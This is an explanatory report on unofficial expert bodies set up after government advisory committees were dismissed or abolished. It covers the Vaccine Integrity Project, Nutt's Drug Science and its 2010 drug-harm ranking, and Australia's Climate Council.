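# Independent rival advisory bodies founded by ousted and resigning government experts

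## What are rival advisory bodies, and what do experts lose when they leave government?

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) is a panel of outside experts that has advised the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines since 1964. On 9 June 2025, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 of its members. About six weeks earlier, a research centre at the University of Minnesota had launched the Vaccine Integrity Project to find out whether people outside government could do part of the committee's work if the official system broke down. The project later began reviewing the vaccine evidence itself.

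The project is a rival advisory body, an unofficial expert group that does, or claims to do, the work of an official scientific committee. Similar bodies have appeared in the UK over drugs and Covid-19, in Australia over climate change, and in the US over air pollution and climate. Most formed after a dismissal or a closure, and the people who had just lost their seats often ran them. Whether anyone believed these bodies and whether anyone with power acted on what they said are separate questions.

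Roger Pielke Jr, who led a University of Colorado Boulder study of Covid-19 science advice in 16 countries, uses the broader term "shadow science advice". His *Shadow Science Advice* defines it as "Formal or informal mechanisms of advice established outside of governmental science advisory processes" that offer policy makers a legitimate, authoritative and credible counterweight to the official view. He took the word "shadow" from the British shadow cabinet, the opposition politicians who each follow a minister's work. A shadow cabinet opposes the government's policies but accepts its right to govern, and Pielke expects the same loyalty from experts. He says they should not attack the legitimacy of official advisers and should be clear about their own role, and that someone should keep checking what their advice contributes.

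Pielke's example of good conduct is the Dutch Red Team, a volunteer group that was open about opposing the government's Covid-19 policy and having no official status. It withdrew from public activity when it began to fear that repeating its advice would feed unrest. By contrast, he describes the conduct of Scott Atlas of Stanford University as disloyal opposition. Atlas's public attacks on official US advice won him so much attention that President Trump made him his chief pandemic adviser.

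The concept of shadow advice is useful but very broad. It includes one-off declarations, and Pielke counts his own research project as an example. The definition also describes the advice as legitimate and credible, which needs to be checked for each group. Pielke (2023) does not assume it in *Improve how science advice is provided to governments*, where he says that such groups often have real expertise but sometimes centre on fringe views or political agendas. He credits shadow advice in the Philippines with improving decisions, but worries that elsewhere it reduced public trust in experts.

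### Six cases and how they began

| Official body | What the government did, and the reason it gave | Rival body | Founded | Founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), UK | The home secretary dismissed its chair, David Nutt, in October 2009, saying that he could not both advise the government and campaign against its policy | Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, now Drug Science | January 2010 | Nutt and colleagues, some of whom had resigned from the council |
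| Climate Commission, Australia | A newly elected government abolished it in September 2013, to save money and avoid duplication | Climate Council | September 2013 | Tim Flannery and other former commissioners |
| Particulate matter panel of the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC), US | The Environmental Protection Agency disbanded the panel in October 2018, saying that the seven-member CASAC would do the review itself | Independent Particulate Matter Review Panel | October 2019 | Former members of the panel, with the Union of Concerned Scientists as convener |
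| Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), UK | No dismissal: SAGE went on sitting, at first with a secret membership | Independent SAGE | May 2020 | David King, a former government chief scientific adviser |
| ACIP, US | The health secretary removed all 17 members in June 2025, citing conflicts of interest and a loss of public trust | Vaccine Integrity Project | April 2025 | Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota |
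| Authors of the sixth National Climate Assessment, US | The government released some 400 authors in April 2025, saying that it was re-evaluating the report's scope | US Climate Collection | May 2025 | The American Geophysical Union and the American Meteorological Society |

These bodies began in different ways. Nutt lost his post, and several colleagues resigned in protest. Flannery's whole commission was abolished. In the air pollution case, the government closed a panel of specialists but kept the committee that the panel had served. The climate assessment authors lost their task, but two long-established scientific societies stepped in.

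King, the founder of Independent SAGE, had not been sacked. He had been chief scientific adviser from 2000 to 2008, and the official SAGE was still meeting when he started his own group. Melanie Smallman, a researcher at University College London who had worked for two departmental chief scientific advisers, wrote in the week of the launch that it followed weeks of secrecy about who sat on SAGE. There was also speculation that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's adviser, had influenced SAGE's meetings. *What the COVID-19 pandemic reveals about science, policy and society* quotes King's own explanation that SAGE's communication was unclear and that the press could not challenge the government's senior scientists. Some of his recruits also advised the official SAGE, so "rival" fits this case only loosely.

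The Vaccine Integrity Project began as a contingency plan at the University of Minnesota's Center for Infectious Disease Research and Policy (CIDRAP), which Osterholm directs. The launch announcement, *CIDRAP launches Vaccine Integrity Project*, describes an eight-member steering committee that would consult doctors' associations, insurers, state officials and vaccine makers, and would discuss what should trigger "activation and deactivation" of any outside effort. CIDRAP's press list dates the announcement to 24 April 2025, well before Kennedy acted.

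When the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced the removal of the ACIP members in June 2025, it said the committee had been a "rubber stamp" for industry. It also complained that President Biden had appointed all 17 members, which would have kept the new administration from choosing a majority until 2028. In a *Wall Street Journal* article that HHS republished, Kennedy wrote that most members had received substantial funding from drug companies, though he thought most of them meant well. *Federal Advisory Committees*, a paper from the American Action Forum, a policy institute, found that federal payment records showed transactions with the vaccine industry for only five of the 17. The two claims measure slightly different things, but they are hard to reconcile.

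### What the members leave behind

Experts who leave an official committee take their knowledge and reputations with them. They lose mostly the machinery of government, and most importantly the statutory role, the place in a decision that the law gives to the official committee. ACIP decides very little by itself. It gives advice, which the government typically follows, as Pielke points out in *Whose Experts?*. But other things legally depend on that advice. The American Action Forum notes that ACIP has statutory authority over which vaccines children from low-income families get free. The public-health newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist, in *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*, adds insurance coverage, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and veterans' benefits. None of this follows automatically when an outside panel makes the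 same recommendation.

How far the role binds a government is in dispute. HHS argued in court that ACIP was a "purely advisory entity" and that Kennedy could change the vaccine schedule without its vote. In March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, temporarily blocked both the new schedule and most of Kennedy's replacement members (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026, *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*). The government appealed, and for now nobody is filling the committee's statutory role. At a hearing on 6 October 2026, the government's lawyer complained that the ruling was keeping the committee from meeting at all (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*).

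An official advisory role gives experts a claim on officials' attention. The CDC director is supposed to consider ACIP's advice before recommending a vaccine, but no official is obliged even to acknowledge an outside body. Pielke thinks elected leaders may reject advice but should tell the public what it was and why they did not take it. That demand is reasonable when a minister has an official committee, but much harder to make on behalf of volunteers whom the minister never consulted.

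The official committee also has some power over timing, because US vaccine decisions have had to wait for ACIP's votes. A rival body can publish at any time but cannot delay a decision. After the court ruling led ACIP to cancel its March 2026 meeting, one member told CNN that there were pressing issues that might need action. However, officials can sometimes act without their committee. In February 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cancelled a meeting at which its own vaccine committee was to discuss flu strains, and a month later officials made the recommendations without it.

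Experts who leave government can also lose early access to unpublished data. Whitty and Collet-Fenson (2021) recall in *Formal and informal science advice in emergencies* that scientists in India gave British government scientists important information on the Delta variant of Covid-19 before publishing it. People outside that network had to wait. The disadvantage varies by subject. Much of the virus's genetic data went straight into an open database, and preprints (papers released before peer review) narrowed the gap further. Official status does not guarantee access either. According to Your Local Epidemiologist, CDC scientists could not present their own data to the ACIP that Kennedy appointed.

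Whitty, who was England's chief medical officer and co-chaired SAGE during the pandemic, and his co-author explain that the UK's standing expert committees draw mainly on independent academics but have a scientific secretariat inside government. Much of the supporting research came from scientists working unpaid and out of hours. A sacked adviser may therefore lose little or no salary, but still lose the paid staff who find papers, write drafts and chase replies.

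Experts who leave government are also freed from some burdens. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires official US committees to work openly, have a fair balance of members and stay generally free of conflicts of interest, but it does not govern private groups. However, outsiders can enforce those rules against official committees, as Murphy's ruling showed when he found that only six of ACIP's 15 new members appeared to have meaningful experience in vaccines. A rival body has to write its own rules on membership and money and persuade people that it follows them.

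### Evidence reviews and recommendations

Official committees often review evidence and make recommendations at the same time. An evidence review is a systematic summary of what studies show, without any statement of what should be done. A review of a vaccine might report how far it cuts hospital admissions among healthy children and how often it causes a serious side effect. A recommendation on whether every healthy child should have it also depends on its cost, what else the money could buy, and how much weight parents' choice deserves. *A framework for scientific advice on health*, a set of principles from a European network of advisory bodies, includes ethical, cultural and societal values alongside the evidence in its definition of scientific advice.

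Pielke's earlier work sorts advisers by their role in decisions. *The Problem of Expertise in Knowledge Societies* summarises his categories. A "science arbiter" answers factual questions without telling the decision-maker what to prefer. An "issue advocate" argues for one course of action, while an "honest broker" sets out the options and leaves the choice to the decision-maker.

In practice, science and policy are hard to separate. Smallman describes how former colleagues in government tried to give ministers two papers on each subject, a public one on the science and a confidential one on policy. They gave up after several months of testing because the policy under consideration had shaped the scientific questions, so nobody could describe the science without revealing the policy.

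She also describes the dispute over badgers and cattle tuberculosis. An independent group that the government appointed in 1998 reported in 2007 that the best way to limit the disease was to test cattle and control their movement, not to cull badgers. David King, then the chief scientific adviser, convened a second panel, which recommended culling in the worst-hit areas. The second panel had looked only at how culling affects infection, while the first had a broader remit, so their advice could conflict without either group being dishonest or incompetent.

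A rival body therefore has to choose whether to make recommendations or only review evidence. If it only reviews evidence, it is harder to accuse of campaigning, but it doesn't directly tell doctors or insurers what to do. If it makes recommendations, it takes on value judgements that no elected government asked it to make.

### Credibility, influence and legitimacy

Credibility here means an audience's belief that a body is competent and honest. Influence means that the body's work changed a decision, a rule, a purchase or someone's behaviour. People easily confuse the two, especially scientists, who tend to assume that good work gets used.

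Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, explain why it often does not. Information needs three attributes in the eyes of its users:

- Salience is its relevance to the choices they actually face, which includes arriving at the right time.
- Credibility is whether it meets their standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy.
- Legitimacy is whether they see the process behind it as unbiased and fair, with due regard for different interests and values.

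Falling short on any one of them can be enough for people to ignore the work. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, for instance, was a large scientific exercise, but its intended readers, the countries party to the biodiversity convention, had little interest in the questions it covered and largely ignored it. The attributes can also conflict, since separating scientists from politics may make them more believable but less useful. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003), a journal article by the same research team, makes the same argument.

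Cash and colleagues drew their evidence from water management, farming research, El Niño forecasts and fisheries, so applying their scheme to sacked advisers is a stretch, though probably a fair one. They observe that people who cannot judge the science themselves rely on two proxies, who took part and which organisations stand behind the work. A dismissed expert keeps most or all of what those proxies measure. The expert's advice loses salience at once, because the expert no longer has a part in the decision. Its legitimacy becomes open to dispute. The members of a rival body chose themselves, but they can reply that a minister who picks advisers for their loyalty has no better claim. Kennedy's published case against the old ACIP was largely about legitimacy, since he complained of conflicts of interest and closed meetings, which are matters of process.

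Whether the official committee is still working also matters. Cash and colleagues imagine a decision-maker hearing from two scientists who disagree, and expect the more credible one to prevail if both are equally relevant. Independent SAGE was in that position, competing with a body the government listened to. The Vaccine Integrity Project now has no functioning ACIP to compete with, so it can be heard more easily, but it has none of the committee's legal powers.

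The evidence that a rival body is credible differs by audience. For scientists, it might be peer-reviewed publication, citations, or a professional society adopting the body's findings. For officials, it might be an invitation to testify or to share data, and for the public, surveys that ask about the body by name. Press coverage is weak evidence, since journalists also quote people because they are angry and easy to reach.

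Influence is harder to establish. The best evidence is a decision that changed after the body reported, a document or an official's testimony that connects the two, and some reason to think that the change would not have happened anyway. Agreement alone is weak evidence. The American Action Forum cites a study in which the FDA sided with its official committees in 88 percent of drug approval cases over ten years, but an agency and a committee that read the same trial results will often agree without either influencing the other. In *Following the science?*, an interview study in five European countries, members of government advisory boards said that governments did not always use their evidence, or used it late, and some felt that politicians were hiding behind them. Whitty and Collet-Fenson write that critical commentary from outsiders during the pandemic was often useful and tended to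 carry more weight when backed by data and analysis. They do not count cases, but Whitty was among the people who received the commentary.

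## Could sacked drug advisers do the official council's work without it?

David Nutt lost the chair of the ACMD in October 2009 after arguing publicly that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than LSD, ecstasy and cannabis. Five members of the council resigned in protest.

Four of the five had joined Nutt by January 2010, when he launched the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs. It had 14 members, and he promised "the truth about drugs unfettered by political interference" (Corbyn, 2010, *Nutt unveils independent alternative on drugs*). The charity that had hosted the lecture that led to his dismissal helped him plan the committee and ran it as one of its own projects for the first few years, according to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Looking back on the establishment of Drug Science*. The committee later became a separate organisation and took the name Drug Science.

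Nutt hoped that the ACMD would use his committee's advice and that the government might even pay for some of the committee's work. But he also told reporters, in remarks carried by the Taipei Times, that the resignations had left the council as "a body made up of drug treatment people, police and magistrates". Les Iversen, the council's new interim chair, sent Nutt an email welcoming the committee. Nutt told Laursen, who covered the launch in *Sacked drugs advisor launches private panel*, that five serving ACMD members were interested in sitting on both bodies. The Home Office confirmed that they could.

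However, the Home Office pointed out that the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 sets out the ACMD's functions, and said it had no plans to change them. The Act sorts illegal drugs into three classes, with the heaviest penalties for class A and the lightest for class C. Ministers must consult the ACMD before they move a drug between classes, although they can ignore its advice. They had no duty to consult Nutt's committee, but it could still review evidence, and its first big project finished a job that the council had started.

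### How the 2010 ranking worked

*Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010), published in the *Lancet*, ranked 20 drugs by the harm they do in the UK. Nutt had co-written a simpler ranking in 2007. For the new one he brought in Lawrence Phillips of the London School of Economics, a specialist in multi-criteria decision analysis, a method for comparing options that differ in many ways. The ACMD had chosen the criteria at a special meeting in 2009. Members of Nutt's committee and two invited specialists then scored the drugs in a one-day workshop.

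The group scored the drugs on 16 criteria. Nine covered harm to the person who takes the drug, such as fatal overdose, dependence, and the loss of a job or a home. The other seven covered harm to everyone else, including injuries, crime, family breakdown and the cost to the economy. For each criterion, the group gave the worst drug 100 and scored the others in proportion, with zero for no harm, so a drug that scored 50 did half as much harm of that kind as the worst one.

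A score of 100 for environmental damage should presumably count for less than 100 for deaths, so the group also has to weight the criteria. It uses "swing weighting", in which members judge how much the step from 0 to 100 on one criterion matters compared with the same step on another. They then scale the weights to add up to 100 percent. A drug's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight of its criterion.

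Here is a small example with invented numbers, two drugs and only three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Drug A's score | Drug B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal overdose | 50% | 100 | 40 |
| Dependence | 30% | 20 | 100 |
| Crime | 20% | 50 | 100 |
| **Weighted total** | | **66** | **70** |

Drug A gets 50 + 6 + 10 = 66 and drug B gets 20 + 30 + 20 = 70, so B looks slightly worse. A second group might accept every score but care more about deaths, and set the weights at 60, 25 and 15 percent. Drug A would then get 72.5 and drug B would get 64, so A would look worse.

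In the real exercise alcohol scored highest with 72, followed by heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54. Alcohol's lead came from harm to other people, which supplied 46 of its points, against 21 for heroin and 17 for crack. Harm to users supplied only about 26, less than for crack (37), heroin (34) or methamphetamine (32). The finding spread roughly as "alcohol is worse than heroin", which is a claim about British society as a whole and doesn't show which of the two is safer to take.

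### What the critics objected to

The most thorough attack came from three American policy researchers in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness* (Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson, 2011). They first objected to the weights. Nutt's group had decided that deaths directly from a drug, mostly overdoses, should count 80 percent as heavily as deaths to which it contributes, such as those from cancer and road accidents. No experiment could confirm or refute that figure, because it expresses how much the panel thought each harm mattered. The critics saw no reason to assume that scientists' values match the electorate's.

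Supporters of the method mostly concede this. Broman (2026), who led a later American version, writes that the weights cannot come from data, and proposes a public consultation in which politicians, police and people who use drugs give their own. Supporters argue that the method at least keeps facts and values separate, so others can change the values and see how the results change. Changing them makes little difference to alcohol's position. The 2010 weights gave 46 percent of the total to harm to users and 54 percent to harm to others. Based on the published part scores, harm to users would have to count for nearly 70 percent before crack overtook alcohol. People could reasonably give it that much weight, but the panel gave it far less. The order of drugs with closer totals is more sensitive to the weights, and heroin's one-point lead over crack is meaningless.

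A more technical complaint was that the panel added harm to users, which it scored per person, to harm to others, which it scored mainly for the whole country. Caulkins and his co-authors compare tobacco, which got 26, with GHB, a sedative used as a party drug, which got 19. Britain had about 8.5 million smokers and about 50,000 GHB users, so hardly anyone would believe that tobacco did only a third more harm to society. The panel had judged the two drugs about equally bad for each user, and the difference in the number of users had little effect on the totals. I think this is the clearest flaw in the paper.

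A harder problem is that some of the harm the panel counted, such as crime, policing costs and pollution from makeshift laboratories, comes from prohibition or the way a government enforces it. A ranking made under today's laws therefore can't show what would happen under different ones. The critics say the ranking would be a good guide if a government could pick one drug and make all its harms vanish, but changing a drug's class removes some harms and may create others. They add that drugs interact. A cut-off anywhere between 27 and 54 on the 2010 scale would ban crack but permit powder cocaine, which is easily made into crack.

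A single harm score hides differences in how drugs cause harm and in how they affect different users. Heroin kills many people by overdose but does little damage to their organs, even over years, whereas nicotine rarely kills by overdose but smoking kills on a huge scale decades later. According to a commentary made available by TNI, a research and advocacy institute, it is invalid to attribute harm to a drug at all without specifying the user, the dose and the setting. Adding harms together can also mislead, because some matter more in combination. Caulkins and his colleagues point out that a substance that caused dependence but no other harm would be like water, and a deadly one with no appeal would be like arsenic. Neither is much of a social problem, but a drug that is both deadly and addictive is.

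Their alternative was a "harm matrix", with a row for each drug under each legal regime and a column for each kind of harm. Policy makers would read across the rows and weigh the harms themselves.

Nutt replied, in a debate organised by the journal *Addiction*, that his work "ain't perfect but is nevertheless good enough to be useful". Medical Xpress' *Revisiting the David Nutt debate* (2011), a publisher's press release, presents this as a defence of the 2007 ranking, though much of the criticism was aimed at the 2010 one. He also argued that politicians already reduce each drug's harms to a single point when they put it in a class. Two Canadian researchers, Benedikt Fischer and Perry Kendall, took his side on practical grounds, arguing that even a flawed scale would be a great advance because governments were ignoring the evidence altogether. Caulkins and his co-authors replied that any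 difficulty the public has in grasping several dimensions should be overcome and does not excuse a bad method.

Nutt's point about classes has some force for illegal drugs. Britain's classes are supposed to reflect how dangerous drugs are, and a rough ranking is enough to show that it is odd to put ecstasy and heroin together in class A. The ranking is much less useful for deciding whether to ban alcohol or legalise any other drug. It falls between an evidence review and a recommendation, because it includes value judgements but recommends nothing.

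### Repeats in other countries

Researchers have since repeated the exercise with new panels in five other places.

| Panel | Published | Highest totals |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 2010 | Alcohol 72, heroin 55, crack 54 |
| European Union | 2015 | Alcohol 72, heroin 55, crack 50 |
| Australia | 2019 | Alcohol, then methamphetamine |
| New Zealand | 2023 | Alcohol, then methamphetamine |
| Canada | 2026 | Alcohol 79, tobacco 45, nonprescription opioids 33 |
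| US | 2026 | Fentanyl 90, methamphetamine 84, crack 83 |

Each place's totals are relative to its own worst drug on each criterion, so Canada's 79 does not mean alcohol does more damage there than in Britain.

Some of the newer panels tried to fix the faults. *The Australian drug harms ranking study* (Bonomo, Norman and colleagues, 2019) added a supplementary analysis that allowed for the number of users, and cigarettes rose from fifth place to second. The New Zealand team, which describes its work on Drug Science's website, produced separate results for young people. Crépault, Russell and colleagues (2026) went furthest in *Drug harms in Canada*, where their panel counted the number of users on every criterion, explicitly to answer the critics, and tobacco came second. They also accept that their scores reflect Canada's current laws as well as pharmacology, but they did not try to estimate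 harm under different laws, so the genie objection still applies.

The totals in *European rating of drug harms* are almost identical to the British ones, and Broman reports a correlation of 0.87 between the American and British scores for the drugs that both panels covered. He takes this as a sign that the findings are valid. I'm more cautious, because the later panels were not independent of the original. Nutt co-wrote the Australian and Canadian papers, and Phillips ran the scoring sessions in both Canada and the US. The later panels also started from the same list of criteria and could look up the earlier results. The agreement shows that drug experts in rich countries see these harms in much the same way, but it isn't an outside check on whether they are right. However, the American panel put alcohol fifth, with a score of 73, so the method doesn't always rank the same drug first.

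Accounts differ even on what the original measured. Crépault and colleagues say the earlier studies did not consider the number of users when they scored harm to users. Phillips, who was there, told the American panel that experts in the previous exercises had considered this.

### Did ministers listen?

The committee did well by the scientific tests of credibility. It had existed for less than a year when it produced the ranking, which became a standard reference in its field. Each of the later panels built on the ranking, and journalists used it for years to judge drug laws. The Economist's *What is the most dangerous drug?*, for example, compares it with the United Nations' drug schedules, which put ecstasy, LSD and magic mushrooms alongside heroin.

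Nutt's opinions at the launch and his committee's 2010 ranking can be compared with the ACMD's advice and with what the British government did.

| Drug | Nutt or his committee | ACMD | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannabis | Should be class C | Keep in class C (2008) | Moved to class B in 2009 |
| Ecstasy | Does not belong in class A | Move to class B (2009) | Kept in class A |
| Ketamine | Perhaps too dangerous for class C | Move to class B (2013) | Moved to class B in 2014 |
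| Khat, a leaf that people chew as a stimulant | Near the bottom of the 2010 ranking | Do not ban (2013) | Banned as class C in 2014 |

In all four cases ministers chose the stricter course, following the ACMD's advice only when it favoured tighter control. They did the same in 2023, when they banned nitrous oxide (laughing gas) against the council's recommendation. The obvious way to judge Drug Science is to compare its influence with what its founders would have had if they had stayed on the council. The government had already overruled the council on cannabis and ecstasy before Nutt was sacked, so his dismissal lost him little influence over policy on the drugs that politicians worried about most.

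Nutt's committee came closest to success with ketamine. He questioned the drug's legal classification at the committee's launch, and the committee put it on its first work plan. Four years later the law changed in the direction he had suggested. But by then the ACMD had done its own review, and evidence was mounting that heavy use damages the bladder. The agreement between the two groups is weak evidence of the committee's influence, especially since some of its members had recently served on the ACMD.

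At its first meeting, on 14 January 2010, Nutt's committee agreed to investigate mephedrone, a stimulant that shops and websites were selling legally. In April the government banned the drug on the ACMD's advice. Consulting the ACMD met the Act's consultation requirement, so ministers could go ahead whatever Nutt's committee eventually concluded.

The sacked advisers could do the scientific part of the council's work, and arguably did it more visibly than the council had, but they couldn't put questions before ministers as the council could. As far as the public record shows, the ranking hasn't changed any drug's class in Britain.

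### From advising on the law to collecting patient data

Ministers did relax the law on medical cannabis, a change Nutt had long wanted, but it is hard to identify a point at which his organisation changed the outcome. Since November 2018, specialist doctors in Britain have been able to prescribe cannabis products. The pressure came mainly from the families of children with severe epilepsy, whose cases were prominent in the news that summer, and the formal advice came from England's chief medical officer and the ACMD.

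Drug Science found a role after the law changed to allow cannabis prescriptions. There was little trial evidence to guide them, and in 2019 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on treatments, recommended cannabis products for only a few conditions. Drug Science set up Project Twenty21, which it calls the UK's first medical cannabis registry, partly with industry money. A registry records how patients get on with a medicine they are already taking. It is cheaper than a trial and can include people whom trials turn away. But it has no comparison group, so if patients report less pain after three months, the cannabis may have helped, or they may have expected to feel better, or those who felt no better may have stopped answering. Researchers can use registry data to choose which trials to run, but the data would be a weak basis for telling the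 health service to pay for a treatment.

Drug Science's patient registries go beyond the ACMD's ordinary work of reviewing evidence and advising on the law. By early 2026 the charity had a chief medical officer and a small research staff, and described its mission partly in terms of drugs that "heal not harm". One of its managers had contributed to what the charity calls the world's largest project collecting real-world data on medical psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms. Nutt was still its chief scientific officer, and disclosed in the Canadian paper that he was also a paid part-time executive at a company developing ketamine and MDMA therapies. The charity's earlier work continued too, since the Canadian paper, published in January 2026, lists Drug Science as Nutt's affiliation.

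If Britain loosens its rules on psychedelics, clinical trials will probably deserve more credit than the harm ranking. Treatment with these drugs remains illegal outside approved research, and the medicines regulator has been waiting for the results of a large psilocybin trial by the company Compass Pathways, according to *England considers using "magic" mushrooms against depression* (2026), a report by the Greek broadcaster Skai. Nutt is involved in that kind of research, but through his university post as head of Imperial College London's psychedelic research centre.

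A patient from a 2022 Imperial trial went to court after the legal aid authorities refused to fund her application for a Home Office licence to keep taking psilocybin under medical supervision. She has had severe anorexia since her teens and improved after taking the drug in the trial. The High Court quashed the refusal in 2026 and ordered a fresh decision on the funding (Solicitors Journal, *High court upholds client's legal aid*, 2026). She still needs the licence because psilocybin remains in class A. Nutt had said at his committee's launch that it possibly did not belong there.

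## What became of Australia's Climate Council after the public paid to revive it?

Julia Gillard's Labor government set up Australia's Climate Commission in February 2011 to inform the public about climate science, international action and the economics of carbon pricing. The commission had no statutory role and a budget of A$5.4 million over four years. Its chief was Tim Flannery, a zoologist and popular writer. Davis's *Climate Commission abolished by Abbott* (2013) quotes him as saying that its purpose was to provide "authoritative, easy-to-understand and apolitical information". In two and a half years the commissioners published 27 reports and met more than 20,000 people in person.

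The commissioners briefed ministers on their reports, but "we didn't comment on policy", Will Steffen, a climate scientist who sat on the commission, told Chemistry World (*Climate Council will continue to provide independent advice after raising A$1 million*). An outside body could therefore do the commission's whole job if it had the money, whereas Nutt's committee could not do all of the ACMD's.

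On 19 September 2013, the second day of Tony Abbott's conservative Coalition government, the environment minister, Greg Hunt, abolished the commission. He said he wanted to "streamline government processes and avoid duplication of services", and that his department would provide independent climate advice instead. Hunt estimated the savings at A$580,000 that financial year and up to A$1.6 million a year afterwards, according to Eco-Business' *Abbott shuts down Climate Commission*. A commentator in MacroBusiness' *Coalition axes climate department* (2013) thought the abolition was a good move. The article also mentioned Flannery's part-time salary of A$180,000. *Axing the Climate Commission splits Australians from science*, in The Conversation, objected that no independent body was left to explain the science in simple terms. Hunt's promise did not really meet that objection, because his department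 worked for him.

Hunt also began work on scrapping the Climate Change Authority, according to SBS News' *Abbott abolishes Climate Commission*. The Authority is a separate official body that advises the government on targets for cutting emissions. Because an Act of Parliament had created it, Hunt needed Parliament's approval to close it, and the Senate refused. The Authority still advises governments.

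### Who paid, and how much

The former commissioners opened their appeal around midnight on 23 September, four days after the abolition. Pro Bono Australia's *Flannery Leads Not for Profit Climate Council* (2013) reported that more than 1,000 people had given about A$35,000 by ten the next morning. By about one o'clock that afternoon, 5,400 donors had given A$160,000, and the new Climate Council hoped to raise A$500,000 by the end of the week. SBS News' *Climate Council nets $1m in donations* put the total after a week at A$1 million from 20,000 people, an average of A$50 each. The previous Australian crowdfunding record was apparently A$243,480, for a video game.

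Accounts of the Climate Council's 2013 fundraising agree much more closely on the amount raised than on the number of donors. In its first annual report, the Climate Council (2014) said that more than 16,000 people had given A$1.1 million in ten days, and it still uses those figures on its website. But its 2024–25 report thanks only 14,000 "Founding Friends". The higher figure may have counted donations rather than people.

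On launch day, experts raised doubts about the Council's independence in The Conversation's *Loved by the crowd, but will the new Climate Council be truly independent?*. Deb Verhoeven of Deakin University, who had helped run a research crowdfunding project, thought it was a mistake to collect the money through the Council's own website because a crowdfunding platform would have kept donors at arm's length. Tony Wood of the Grattan Institute, a policy think tank, had "no doubt" that the government would treat the Council's work as less than independent and see its creation as a step to the left.

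Flannery said that any donor who asked the Council to do or say something would get their money back. Gerry Hueston, a fellow commissioner and former president of BP Australasia, ruled out accepting large gifts with conditions attached. Hunt wished them luck and said their appeal proved that the commission "didn't have to be a taxpayer-funded body".

He was right about the money. The Council took in A$2.12 million in donations in its first financial year, more than the commission's annual budget, and spent only A$912,417. The councillors worked unpaid for the first six months, and supporters donated services worth A$216,000. But public funding had given the commissioners a reason to stay out of party politics, since they needed to be acceptable to whoever won the next election. Relying on donors doesn't give the councillors that reason, and some donors would prefer a political fight.

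### From explaining the science to campaigning

At first the Council did much the same work as the commission. Steffen said its members had agreed to keep avoiding policy, and Flannery told The Conversation, "we don't do analysis of government". Within days they published a plain-language guide to the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body. They had also chosen bushfires for their first major report. When fires broke out near Sydney that October, journalists kept phoning Lesley Hughes, a biologist and one of the report's authors, so the Council released the main findings early.

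By June 2014 the Climate Council had published a report on Australia's ageing coal-fired power stations. The report's lead author said that the country "must act now" to prepare for clean energy. That is a recommendation, although a supporter quoted in that year's annual report admired the Council for choosing "communication rather than advocacy".

The Climate Council gradually took up policy advocacy, and it has been open about the change. Its *Financial report for the year ended 30 June 2023*, filed with the charity regulator, still gave its objective as communicating accurate information but listed policy recommendations among its activities. A year later, the Climate Council (2024) described its focus as "shaping and winning national debates". Its *About Us* page now reads, "We advocate for climate policies and solutions that can rapidly drive down emissions".

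It grew a lot over the same period. The figures for 2017 to 2023 come from CivicGraph's *Climate Council of Australia Limited*, which copies the regulator's data, and the last two come from the Climate Council's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025).

| Year to June | Income (A$ million) | Full-time equivalent staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3.2 | 17 |
| 2018 | 3.4 | 21 |
| 2019 | 3.8 | 25 |
| 2020 | 6.2 | 31 |
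| 2021 | 6.1 | 41 |
| 2022 | 8.3 | 43 |
| 2023 | 7.9 | 44 |
| 2024 | 7.4 | – |
| 2025 | 9.0 | – |

The biggest jump came in the year of the "Black Summer" bushfires of 2019–20. Later appeals also followed alarming news. After the government approved a long extension to a gas project in May 2025, 3,600 people gave more than A$700,000 to a "Fossil Fuel Fighting Fund".

The Council takes no government grants, but taxpayers still help a little because gifts to it have been tax-deductible since August 2015. In 2024–25 it had 5,300 regular donors and 5,800 occasional ones. It thanked several dozen large donors by name, including the Minderoo Foundation, the European Climate Foundation and the trading firm Optiver, but did not say how much each had given. One long-standing donor, the Robert Hicks Foundation, is a trust managed by a company whose chair, Carol Schwartz, also chairs the Council. The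 Council discloses this connection, and nothing suggests that the trust has dictated the Council's findings. Still, Verhoeven's worry about transparency applies more to these large gifts than to the A$50 donations of 2013.

The Council's conduct in the 2025 federal election shows how far it had moved. It ran national television advertisements aimed at "persuadable voters in key electorates", including one in which a former fire commissioner told viewers to vote "like our lives depend on it". It also assessed both the government and the opposition in a scorecard that ranked the Coalition worst on climate, rated Labor as heading "in the right direction" and credited the Greens with strong policies.

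### The former fire chiefs

Greg Mullins, the man in the advertisement, ran the New South Wales fire service for almost 14 years and now sits on the Council. In April 2019, he and 22 other retired emergency service leaders formed Emergency Leaders for Climate Action. The Council counts the group's members among its spokespeople. They wrote to the prime minister, Scott Morrison, to warn him of worsening fires and ask for a meeting. They also wanted the country to have more large firefighting aircraft. In a book extract published by the Climate Council (2021), Mullins recalls taking out a full-page newspaper advertisement and writing again after that May's election.

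Morrison would not meet them (SBS Greek's *Ex-fire chiefs accuse government of inaction on extreme fire conditions*). After the Black Summer began, the group, which by then had 29 members, announced its own national bushfire summit to fill what it called a "leadership vacuum" (SBS News' *Ex-fire chiefs say government 'asleep at the wheel'*). Its demands also grew, with Mullins calling for an end to all new fossil fuel projects (SBS News' *Tackling climate change key to former emergency service chiefs' plan*).

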